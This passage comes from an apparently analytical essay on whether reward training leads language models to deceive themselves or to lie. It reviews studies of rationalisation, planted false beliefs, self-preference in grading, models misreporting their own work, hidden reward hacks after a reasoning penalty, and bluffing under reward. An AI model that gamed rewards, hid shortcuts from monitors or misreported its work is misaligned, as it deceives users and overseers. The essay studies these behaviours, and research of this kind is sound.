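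In four of the tasks, the prompt asked the model to state what it thought was the correct response before it worked through the principles. This encourages the model to defend a choice it has already made. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in one go and had already read the principles when it named its choice. When they told the model to follow the principles rigorously, it complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still fell over training. They ran each experiment only once and give no error bars. They also rewarded the unwanted behaviour on every training prompt, and leave open what would happen if only 5% of the training examples were problematic.

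The experiment's main weakness as evidence of trained self-deception is that the model had no clear fact to get wrong. It could recommend the smaller payoff now while still representing the later one as larger. So the experiment gives good evidence for biased handling of reasons, as in Mele's second condition, but doesn't show that the bias produced a false belief. The argument for the racist essay also makes sincere belief harder to assume, because it was hardly plausible enough to meet Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning. Either a small model accepts very weak arguments, or it can write an argument without being persuaded by it.

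### Defending a belief that nobody rewarded

A model can also invent elaborate justifications for a conclusion it had no reason to favor. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, planted a false belief by editing a model's activations. For example, Ou recorded the activations as the model prepared to write a haiku about a quark and subtracted what haiku prompts have in common. Ou then added the remainder to the model's activations at the end of a prompt asking for a haiku about a cellphone. The word "quark" appeared nowhere in that prompt, and the edit stopped when the model began to write.

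Ou tested six reasoning models on eight pairs of topics. When asked to quote the request word for word, the models named the planted topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. For the four models whose poems could be scored clearly, 95 of 96 haikus were about the planted topic. Warnings barely helped, and even when the prompt went on to name the real topic, only 3% of the answers were about that topic alone.

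Some models then explained the mismatch as the user's mistake. In one case, the prompt asked for a haiku about blockchain, but Ou had planted mitochondria as the topic. The model reasoned that "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", and wrote about mitochondria. In one of the smaller models, Ou found such stories in 8% of the reasoning after a vague warning that something was off, and in 46% after a warning that named the real topic. Otherwise, the reasoning simply asserted the planted topic.

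Nobody had rewarded the models for preferring quarks to cellphones, so these excuses can be explained without a motive. Psychologists call it confabulation when people give a fluent but false explanation for something whose real cause they can't see. Howe and Carroll's model may have been doing something similar. Reward had trained it to choose one option and the prompt called for the opposite, so it may have written whatever reconciled the two.

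Ou also considers whether the edit changed a belief or only damaged the model's reading of its prompt. Two results favour a changed belief. When Ou confined the edit to a closing instruction and left the earlier warning untouched, the model still misquoted the warning in seven of eight cases. When Ou instead put the wrong topic into the prompt as ordinary text, the same warning did correct it.

Other results don't fit the idea that the model holds a single belief and uses it everywhere. In 83 of the 90 cases where the quotation touched on the real topic, the haiku still didn't follow that topic. In some of its reasoning, the model identified the real topic as what the user wanted and then set it aside, which looks more like an override than a sincere mistake.

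### Preferring one's own work

Models can judge their own work too kindly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks come from a project covering work such as graphic design and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

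This preference doesn't establish a motive, because a model uses the same weights to write and to judge. If it fails to detect a missing source while writing a report, it will probably also fail to detect it while grading the report. It may also rate a text highly because the text resembles what it would have written, even if someone else wrote it.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling a model that its own report came from a human and that the human's report was its own. If the model still preferred the report it had written, shared blind spots or a taste for familiar writing would be enough to explain the preference. If it preferred the human's report, it would be favouring whatever it took to be its own work. Even then, it might have learned the habit from human writing, so researchers would also have to check whether the effect grew during reward training.

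### Three ways to read a rationalisation

The shop chatbot argues that the table is probably out of date and that the maker's recent phones all support 5G. This argument could be a performance for a reader, a record of biased reasoning, or a cause of what the chatbot later believes.

The chatbot may still represent the phone as lacking 5G and give the argument only to make its "yes" look acceptable to a reader. In that case, it would be lying.

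Models adapt to whoever they think is judging them. OpenAI took versions of a model saved at successive points during reinforcement learning and taught each one that the grader and another authority had different preferences. The later versions followed the grader's preference more often. When neither authority was the grader, the difference stayed small. The model's honesty in tests also depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. These results concern behaviour in general and don't show that a model wrote any particular argument just to please its judge.

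A model can also mislead a reader without planning to. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* describes models, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro, that misreported their own work. Often their reasoning contained no plan to deceive, only a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done." Models that cheated more on long tasks also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. This may reflect a general indifference to truth, although the developers' priorities could explain both behaviors.

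In this case, the text is an accurate record of biased reasoning. The customer's eagerness has distorted how the chatbot weighs the table, and the chatbot does not privately hold a more accurate judgement. Howe and Carroll meant this possibility when they wrote that a model could sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning.

Once the sentence about the maker's recent phones is in the conversation, it can support the "yes" regardless of why the chatbot wrote it. An argument the chatbot first made only for show could then change what it holds true, much as Ike came to believe his own false diary entry. Unlike Ike, the chatbot wouldn't need to forget anything, because it would see both the product table and the argument against it.

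Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of their model as a monitor. It sometimes caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved it after reading the reasoning, and this happened more often as training went on. If the reasoning can sway a model with the same starting weights, it might also sway the model that wrote it. Ou describes reasoning as an amplifier that builds a small planted concept into hundreds of words of consistent text. In a small test, planting the concept had only a weak effect on a model without reasoning training.

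These readings can be true together. A biased first impression could lead to an argument that then makes the chatbot more certain.

### What would separate the readings

Researchers could start with the stock report. They could copy the conversation just before the chatbot starts reasoning and just after it finishes, then have the chatbot write the report from each copy.

| Stock report before the reasoning | Stock report after the reasoning | Most likely reading |
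|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Performance, or indifference to truth |
| Wrong | Wrong | Record of a judgement that was already biased |
| Correct | Wrong | Cause of a later belief |

The chatbot might give a wrong report after the reasoning because the argument would persuade any similar model, or because training made this chatbot ready to accept it. Giving the same argument to a copy from before the reward training would help tell these explanations apart. If that copy's report also became wrong, the text alone would be enough to mislead it. If the copy's report stayed correct, training must have changed how the chatbot treats such arguments.

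Another experiment would replace the argument with a plain statement that, according to the table, the answer is no, then let the chatbot answer the customer. If the chatbot's answer changed to "no", the argument had been helping to produce the "yes". If the chatbot still answered "yes", the argument wasn't needed, but it could have been either a performance or a record of an earlier judgement. We would need the stock report to tell which.

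A probe run while the chatbot writes its argument might only detect the "no" in the table. The stock report could mislead too, because a lying chatbot might keep up the lie if it thought the customer, or the same grader, would see the report. A few reports, correct or incorrect, would also be weak evidence of how deeply the chatbot held the claim. Measuring that takes a wider set of tests.

Researchers could also test whether the excuses are sincere by convincing the chatbot that nobody will see its reasoning. If the excuses disappeared while the false "yes" remained, they were probably a performance. If the excuses stayed, that would be weaker evidence that they were sincere, since training could have turned a performance into a habit.

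### When training penalises the text

An accident at Google shows why written reasoning can't settle the matter alone. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

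Over the run, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google therefore had good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

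Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. Similarly, a chatbot might stop writing rationalisations during training but keep making the same false claims.

A model that does not mention a shortcut may have recognised it and left it out, or it may have stopped treating it as a shortcut, which would be closer to self-deception. Researchers could test this by showing the trained model its own solutions, presented as somebody else's, and asking which of them cheat. If it picked out the shortcuts it had not mentioned, it could still recognise them, and the penalty had mainly taught it not to write about them.

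## Changing a model's beliefs with documents and prompts

We can't tell from a chatbot's written excuses whether it believes them. Reward can give a chatbot a false belief only if training can make a model believe something false. Researchers have tested this by trying to implant chosen falsehoods. They succeeded with many plausible ones, but they used documents that treat the claim as fact instead of rewarding the model for asserting it.

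### Documents from a false world

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they prepared a description of a world in which it was true, with background, evidence and consequences. A language model turned this into news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then revised them. They trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, the model learns from the documents as it learned from text in pretraining, and nobody scores its answers.

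The facts fell into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Facts | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed the tariffs | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
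| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Basic science or history |

Models usually came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped most with the egregious facts. It made little difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across documents mattered more.

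### How deep the beliefs went

A model that repeats a claim may have learned only a stock reply, so Slocum and colleagues used three measures of how deeply the model held the claim. They compared document training with two other methods. The first was the best of 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions the model reads before a conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the model's weights directly to replace one association with another, such as changing a cake's baking temperature from 350°F to 450°F.

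One measure was whether a model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. A model trained to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F was asked to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or with the truth. Document training and prompting both produced answers that mostly matched the false claim, except when the claim was egregiously false. AlphaEdit largely failed to produce such answers.

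Some false beliefs affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. When all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with more varied documents, but it used the claim much less in distantly related tasks.

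The second measure was resistance to challenge. The researchers told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an August 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, which they had actually rejected. After this instruction, a model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, whereas a model that had the claim only from its prompt gave the real result. Across the facts, the instruction barely lowered belief in document-trained models but lowered it substantially in prompted ones. In four-turn debates, document-trained models often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

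Making a model reason longer didn't consistently reduce its belief in implanted facts either, with any of the four methods the researchers tried. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and lengthened its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One possible reason is that reasoning training doesn't teach models to question what they already believe.

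Egregiously false beliefs were less stable. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Detailed evidence in the prompt had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a full account of what really happened, the model's belief in the false account fell substantially. A search that returned the false account similarly raised the original model's belief in it, so both kinds of model were partly following the text in the prompt.

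The third measure was whether the model represented implanted claims as it represents known truths. The researchers fitted a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, such as whether a named organisation was a company, and applied it to the implanted facts. In both prompted and document-trained models, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except, again, for the egregious facts. This result alone is weak evidence of belief, because the prompted models abandoned many of the claims under pressure.

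### A stricter probe

An ordinary truth probe can show that an implanted claim resembles known truths in a model's activations, but it might miss other differences between them. Slocum and colleagues looked for such differences in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that the model already knew. They fitted a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, labelling the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining topic, repeating this with each topic held out in turn. If the probe correctly classified falsehoods from held-out topics, some direction in the model's activations separated implanted falsehoods from truths across subjects.

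The probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all those dated after the training data and three of the five plausible events from before it. The search found no linear difference between the missed claims and genuine knowledge.

The researchers implanted true facts to stop the probe from succeeding just by recognising material from synthetic documents. When they left these facts out, the probe caught more of the plausible earlier events. Document training therefore leaves a trace that doesn't depend on whether the documents are true.

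The model also doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the stricter probe catches. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that the probe relied partly on features for false statements and conspiracy theories, and partly on features for things being normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have responded to how they described the claims. It also relied on a feature for hypothetical scenarios. This is harder to dismiss as an effect of wording, because a model could treat a claim as part of an imagined world without believing it of the real one.

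### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model would still learn a claim if its training documents included a warning that the claim was false. In one version, they began each document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, they added a summary of the false world and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. The models learned the claims even though, when asked directly, they recognised that such documents weren't trustworthy.

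The researchers got the opposite result when they trained a model on conversations in which the assistant stated the falsehoods. Each conversation began with a system prompt that described the false world, called it false and told the assistant to pretend it was true. The model practised asserting the claims but did not come to believe them. When the researchers removed the prompt after training, it no longer showed the belief, even for plausible falsehoods.

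Conversations with an instruction to pretend did not implant beliefs, but similar conversations without it did, so the conversational format alone can't explain the failure. A bare warning that the information was false weakened belief only in the egregious facts. When the researchers added the instruction to pretend to documents, it weakened beliefs but did not prevent them completely.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary truth-telling alone. A simpler explanation may be that the model could produce the right replies from the system prompt, which already contained the false claims, so training had little need to change its weights. Documents that began with a summary also gave the model the claims in advance, yet training on them still implanted beliefs. This counts against the simpler explanation, though those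 documents weren't conversations. Training on conversations that supplied the same claims without asking the model to pretend would help separate the two explanations.

Under either explanation, the effect of reward could depend on how the model came to give its first rewarded answers. Suppose the shop chatbot sometimes says "yes" because it is playing an agreeable salesperson. Rewarding the yes strengthens whatever produced it, in this case the salesperson role. The chatbot could give that answer thousands of times and still write a correct stock report, much as the pretending model returned to the truth without its system prompt. If some of the original yeses came from misreading the table, reward would strengthen the misreading too.

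The parallel isn't exact. Developers who reward customer satisfaction don't tell a chatbot to pretend, so it would have to take up the role on its own. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, but it seems plausible because models learn from human writing, which is full of salespeople who say what customers want to hear.

A model told to pretend can also stop pretending when a false answer would do real harm. The researchers told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that it believed a false claim, then put it in such situations. On the subtle facts and on events from before the training data ended, it kept to the claim much less often than a document-trained model did.

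### Can a prompt make a model believe something?

Document training takes a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact between the tags before each document. They then gave it facts it had not seen in training.

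The measure counts a response as belief only if the model acts on the claim without naming the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. When the original model went along with a new false fact, it almost always said where the claim came from. By this measure, it believed new false facts 9% of the time on simple questions. That rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000.

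On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model came close to others that had each learned a single fact from 10,000 documents, but it gave up its claims more easily when a user pushed back. Model size may also matter. After similar training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but it was usually openly following what it had read. It acted on the claims without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

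In one stage of the experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the document-trained model for treating falsehoods as true. It received a reward of 1 when it acted on the false fact without naming its source, and 0 otherwise. The model then cited the prompt less often on new facts and matched the single-fact models on some tests. It stuck to its claims better when challenged but did slightly worse on questions that assumed the truth. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without deepening its belief. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect on mentions of shortcuts.

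The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the model's middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". When the original model processed a false claim, these words appeared much more often than when the prompt contained no claim. In the trained model, they were as rare for tagged falsehoods as for truths, both before and after the reward stage.

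This suggests that the model wasn't silently labelling the claims false. But the lens also picked up fewer such words when the researchers put false statements outside the tags, so training may have made the model less likely to flag falsehoods in general. The readings were already low before the reward stage, so they can't show that reward produced a belief.

### Shifts during a conversation

A model's apparent beliefs can change within a single conversation, without any training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations to Google's Gemma 3 27B as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model talked about being conscious. In another, a model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god.

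The researchers first fitted a probe for factual answers on questions with no preceding context. Its readings flipped when a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, which showed that the probe was tracking the answer the conversation called for. They therefore fitted a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to identify the factual answer in both cases.

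Even the better probe reversed on the subject of the conversation, coming to classify factual answers about chakras or the model's consciousness as less factual than false ones. Its readings on basic science stayed fairly stable. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

A further experiment makes a lasting change of belief an unlikely explanation. The researchers gave the model a script in which two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing. The readings shifted much less when the model wrote a science-fiction story at a user's request. The model may therefore represent a claim as factual while speaking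 as someone who believes it, but not while telling an openly fictional story about it.

A shop chatbot could fall between lying and self-deception in the same way. It might represent the phone as having 5G when it plays the salesperson and as lacking 5G when it writes the stock report. A probe run during the sales talk would suggest that reward had reversed what the chatbot holds true, but the chatbot wouldn't believe the claim in the working sense, which requires holding it across tasks.

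A model's actions can change along with its stated positions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of argument with another model. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and 72.7% after an opponent tried to persuade it with information. When it had to choose actions that implied a position, its choices changed in 40.6% and 43.3% of cases, respectively. Ordinary reading can also have an effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts.

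Most of these questions have no agreed right answer, so a changed position isn't a false belief. Geng and colleagues also measured only what the models said and did. Their results show that a change in what a model says can carry over into what it chooses to do, though the two often changed by different amounts. In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions shifted early in a conversation, while actions shifted more as it went on.

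### The marks of narrow training

Beliefs implanted with documents may also differ from those a model acquires in pretraining. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, 20 of them on synthetic documents about false facts. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web pages and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. When they steered the fine-tuned model with this difference, it wrote text that resembled its training documents.

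The researchers gave these activation results to an AI agent, which could also send each model up to five messages. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the activation results did so in 39%, even with 50 messages. The implanted beliefs affected how the models processed text about other subjects, which an ordinary belief about baking should not do.

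Minder and colleagues think this is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes helps the model predict them. Mixing in ordinary text greatly reduced the traces, and with equal amounts the agents generally failed to identify the subject. In one small Llama model, though, mixing also weakened the implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues used an equal mixture in their main experiments, but not in the model with 40 implanted facts, because it would have taken too much computation. Some of what the stricter probe detected could therefore be a result of narrow training.

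These traces don't invalidate the behavioural evidence, since the cake model did write its oven code for 450°F. But they limit how well the cake model represents models whose beliefs formed through broad training, because Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after general chat training.

### What would have to hold for reward

Together, the document experiments show that a model can come to hold a falsehood as true. The models learned these beliefs from text, not from being rewarded for asserting them. Several other conditions would have to be met for reward to have the same effect on a shop chatbot.

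For its belief to change, the chatbot would have to learn the claim in varied enough settings. Slocum and colleagues' paraphrase experiment suggests that repeating "yes, it has 5G" to thousands of customers might teach the chatbot that reply without changing what it writes in the stock report. Written reasoning could add variety, if rewarded rationalisations affect beliefs as documents do, but all of it would still come from sales conversations. The claim would also need to come up often. A chatbot that sells a thousand different phones might never say enough about any one of them to form a belief about it, and could instead learn a general habit of saying yes.

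Reward would have to change a model's beliefs through the model's own words, because reinforcement learning doesn't train it to predict what customers write. When Slocum and colleagues trained on only the assistant's side of conversations, they implanted weaker beliefs than when they trained on both sides, which worked as well as training on documents.

The claim would also have to be plausible to the model, and the model would have to assert it in its ordinary voice. A recent phone could easily support 5G, so plausibility may not be much of an obstacle. It is harder to predict whether the model would use its ordinary voice, because a chatbot that knows it is flattering a customer may be closer to the pretending model than to the one trained on 40,000 documents.

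Finally, the belief would have to persist even though the product table contradicts it. Detailed evidence in the prompt substantially weakened even beliefs that had withstood debate, and the shop chatbot reads "no 5G" in the table every time a customer asks. It could learn to give the table less weight, since reward favours answers that contradict it, but that would be a habit of misreading rather than a lasting belief about the phone.

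## Measurements of belief before and after reward training

Reward training could change only what a shop chatbot tells customers, or it could also change how the chatbot reads the product table. To distinguish these possibilities, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on customer satisfaction in a simulated shop. Before and after training, they recorded what the chatbots claimed about a product and, separately, what the chatbots seemed to believe about it.

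### Claims and beliefs in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues started from 1,200 shopping conversations. In each one they picked the cheapest of three products and the feature that the customer had asked for, because a cheap product with the right feature is the news a customer most wants to hear. They wrote three versions of the product table, in which that product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. A strong language model then read each reply and recorded what the chatbot had claimed. Llama-3-8b gave these results:

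| Product table | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. After training, it claimed an unlisted feature in 79.1% of cases, up from 22.3%, and a missing one in 70.9%, up from 18.8%.

After training, the chatbots' claims still depended partly on the table. Llama-3-8b denied the feature in 25.8% of cases where the table listed it as absent and in 1.2% where the table listed it as present. But Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the claims depend on the table from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

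False claims increased most where the table had no entry for a feature. The odds of a "yes" rose about 21-fold in those cases, compared with about 16-fold where the table showed that the feature was absent. This resembles Sloman and colleagues' finding that people deceive themselves only when a situation is vague. But a chatbot indifferent to the truth would show the same pattern, since an empty entry gives it nothing to contradict.

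Liang and colleagues asked each model whether the product had the feature. The model had to reply with a single digit, 1 for yes or 2 for no, and they took the probability it gave to "1" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between beliefs and claims.

A chatbot that came to believe its own false claims could make many more of them with no rise in its index. In an invented example, a chatbot sells ten phones, five with 5G and five without. It gives each of the first five a 0.9 probability of having 5G and each of the others 0.1, and it claims 5G only for the first five, so its index is 0. Training then leads it to claim 5G for four of the other phones as well. If its beliefs don't change, the correlation between beliefs and claims falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. If its beliefs about those four phones also rise to 0.9, its claims match its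 beliefs again and the index returns to 0.

The index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Much of the growth in claims came from statements that the model rated as unlikely to be true. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

I expect that conclusion to hold for most of the false claims, but the index is an average, and it could rise this much even if the model had come to believe some of them. The question is also unlike a sales conversation. The products have no names, only letters and prices, so a model can answer only by looking at the table. A correct digit shows that the model can still read the table when someone asks plainly, but it could misread the same table while answering an eager customer. Liang and colleagues also caution that the probability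 of one token may not capture everything about a model's uncertainty.

A dishonest answer to the belief question is less of a worry, because a chatbot that repeated its sales pitch there would answer "yes". That would make its beliefs look closer to its claims and lower the index.

### What ordinary post-training leaves in place

Researchers can also measure belief from a model's activations, provided that a probe fitted before training still works afterwards. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, checked this for ordinary post-training, which turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant. The models were not rewarded for particular falsehoods, so the study shows what to expect by default.

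One study compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning and with Meta's finished assistant. For each version, it used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the model's truth direction. The three directions were very similar. The study then used each direction as a probe, building it from five sets of statements and testing it on a sixth. The sets covered topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols.

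On the finished assistant, the base model's probe was 81% to 99% accurate, depending on the topic, and the assistant's own probe was 82% to 99% accurate. The largest gap on any topic was 3.8 points, in favor of the base model's probe. In a second family of models, Mistral-7B, the gaps were at most 4.7 points.

Du and colleagues found similar results with steering. They used the truth direction to turn a model's answer from "TRUE" to "FALSE" or the reverse, and measured how much of the possible change in probability they achieved. Steering the assistant with the base model's direction achieved 66% to 90% of that change, and steering it with its own direction achieved 62% to 88%.

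The method can detect changes, because it detected one in the direction for refusing harmful requests, which differed between the base model and the assistant. The assistant refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%.

A frozen probe, fitted before training and left unchanged, should therefore normally keep working. If it stops working after a model has earned reward for falsehoods, the reward is a plausible cause. But a stable truth direction doesn't show that any particular belief is intact. Du and colleagues tested well-known facts that there was no reason for post-training to change. A self-deceived chatbot could keep the same truth direction and still represent the false claim about its phone as true, as most of Slocum and colleagues' models did with their implanted facts.

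### A reward that makes bluffing pay

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, rewarded models for false answers and then examined their internals. One of their tasks uses short Python functions, half of which contain a planted error. The model can either call a function correct or call it buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a program can confirm by running the function. Tests can reveal a bug but can't prove that there isn't one, so the model gets a fixed reward for answering "correct", even when the function is buggy.

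Logic puzzles provide a more controllable version of the same problem. A puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. For example, given the facts p1 and p2 and the rules "p3 if p1 and p2" and "p4 if p3", the goal p4 follows. If the last rule is "p4 if p6" instead, p4 doesn't follow, because p6 is not a given fact and no rule produces it.

The model can answer that the goal follows and give a proof, or answer that it doesn't and list everything that does follow. A valid proof earns 1. Claiming that the goal follows without a valid proof earns 0.6, a loophole that Bottman and Oblomkov left open on purpose. A correct list earns *r*, and a faulty list earns nothing.

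When the goal does not follow, the model can therefore bluff and collect 0.6 for certain, or attempt the list and collect *r* if it makes no mistakes. Write *b* for the bluff's payment and *p* for the chance that an attempted list is right. Honesty should survive when

*pr*/*b* > 1

The main model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, got 77% of its lists right before reward training. With *r* = 0.621, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.77 × 0.621 = 0.48, compared with 0.6 for a bluff, a ratio of 0.80. With *r* = 0.831, an attempt earns 0.64 on average, and the ratio is 1.07.

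The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers, here eight, to the same prompt, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. At the lower reward, if two of the eight answers bluff and six attempt a list, the average score is 0.51. The bluffs score 0.09 above that, and the attempts score 0.03 below it on average. Training on any group that contains both kinds of answer therefore pushes the model towards bluffing.

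At a ratio of 0.80, the share of goals that the model correctly called underivable fell from about 99% to 1 or 2% within 40 training steps, and then to zero. At 1.07, the share dipped, then ended at 94% in one run and 96% in another. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, including school maths problems where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

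Honesty also survived in some runs that started with the ratio just below 1, because the model got better at writing lists. At 0.95, the share of honest answers fell in all four runs, to 6% in one of them, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By then the model was getting 86 or 87% of its lists right, which had raised the ratio above 1. As a control, the researchers rewarded attempted lists at random, with the same average reward but no check on whether the list was right. Writing better lists then earned the model no extra reward, and honesty collapsed in all four runs.

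The simple threshold doesn't account for the puzzles whose goals do follow. Training on those puzzles teaches the model to answer "it follows", which also makes it somewhat more likely to give that answer on the other puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this effect, so that a training step makes the model more honest only when *pr*/*b* exceeds 1 + κ, where *p* is now weighted towards the puzzles on which the model still gives both answers. κ shrinks as the model settles on the right answer for the puzzles whose goals follow, which explains why honesty dips before recovering in runs just above the threshold.

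The spillover also occurs in the other direction. At a ratio of 3, a reward meant to encourage honesty led two code models to falsely report bugs so often that they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%.

### Inside the collapsed models

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe on the puzzle model before reward training, when it was 99% accurate at telling whether a goal follows. They froze the probe and applied it to ten models that had collapsed into answering "it follows" almost every time.

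The probe still ranked the cases mostly in the right order (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99), but its scores had shifted. At its original cutoff, it now labelled 55% to 98% of the goals that don't follow as following, matching the model's false answers.

| Models | Average score, goals that follow | Average score, goals that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | +22 to +27 | +2 to +13 |
| Still honest | Above the cutoff | −18 to −9 |

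A score above 0 means "follows". In the collapsed models, the scores of goals that don't follow had risen above 0 but were still well below those of goals that do.

Bottman and Oblomkov interpret this as bluffing, in which the model still represents the truth but no longer reports it. A probe refitted on each collapsed model was at least 97.5% accurate, so the information was still there. With a product table, a probe might only be detecting a leftover copy of the "no" in the table. That explanation is less plausible here, because no word in a puzzle gives the answer. The model has to trace the rules, and it must have done at least some of that work before it began to write. Training still rewarded this work, because a valid proof earned more than a bluff when the goal followed from the rules.

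"Bluffing" here need not mean lying, since a model that answers "it follows" to everything may simply be indifferent to truth.

The other reading is that the models' beliefs partly shifted. Slocum and colleagues took a model to show some evidence of believing an implanted falsehood when a probe fitted on ordinary facts labelled it as true. By that standard, the collapsed models had come to represent many of these goals as following. The high AUROC can't rule this out, because a bias that raises every score doesn't change the AUROC, as in the small network.

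I lean towards the bluffing interpretation, partly because the probe read the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its verdict. Before training, the model's verdict almost always matched the truth, so the probe could have learned to detect a mixture of the two. If so, a change in verdict would raise the probe's scores without any change in belief.

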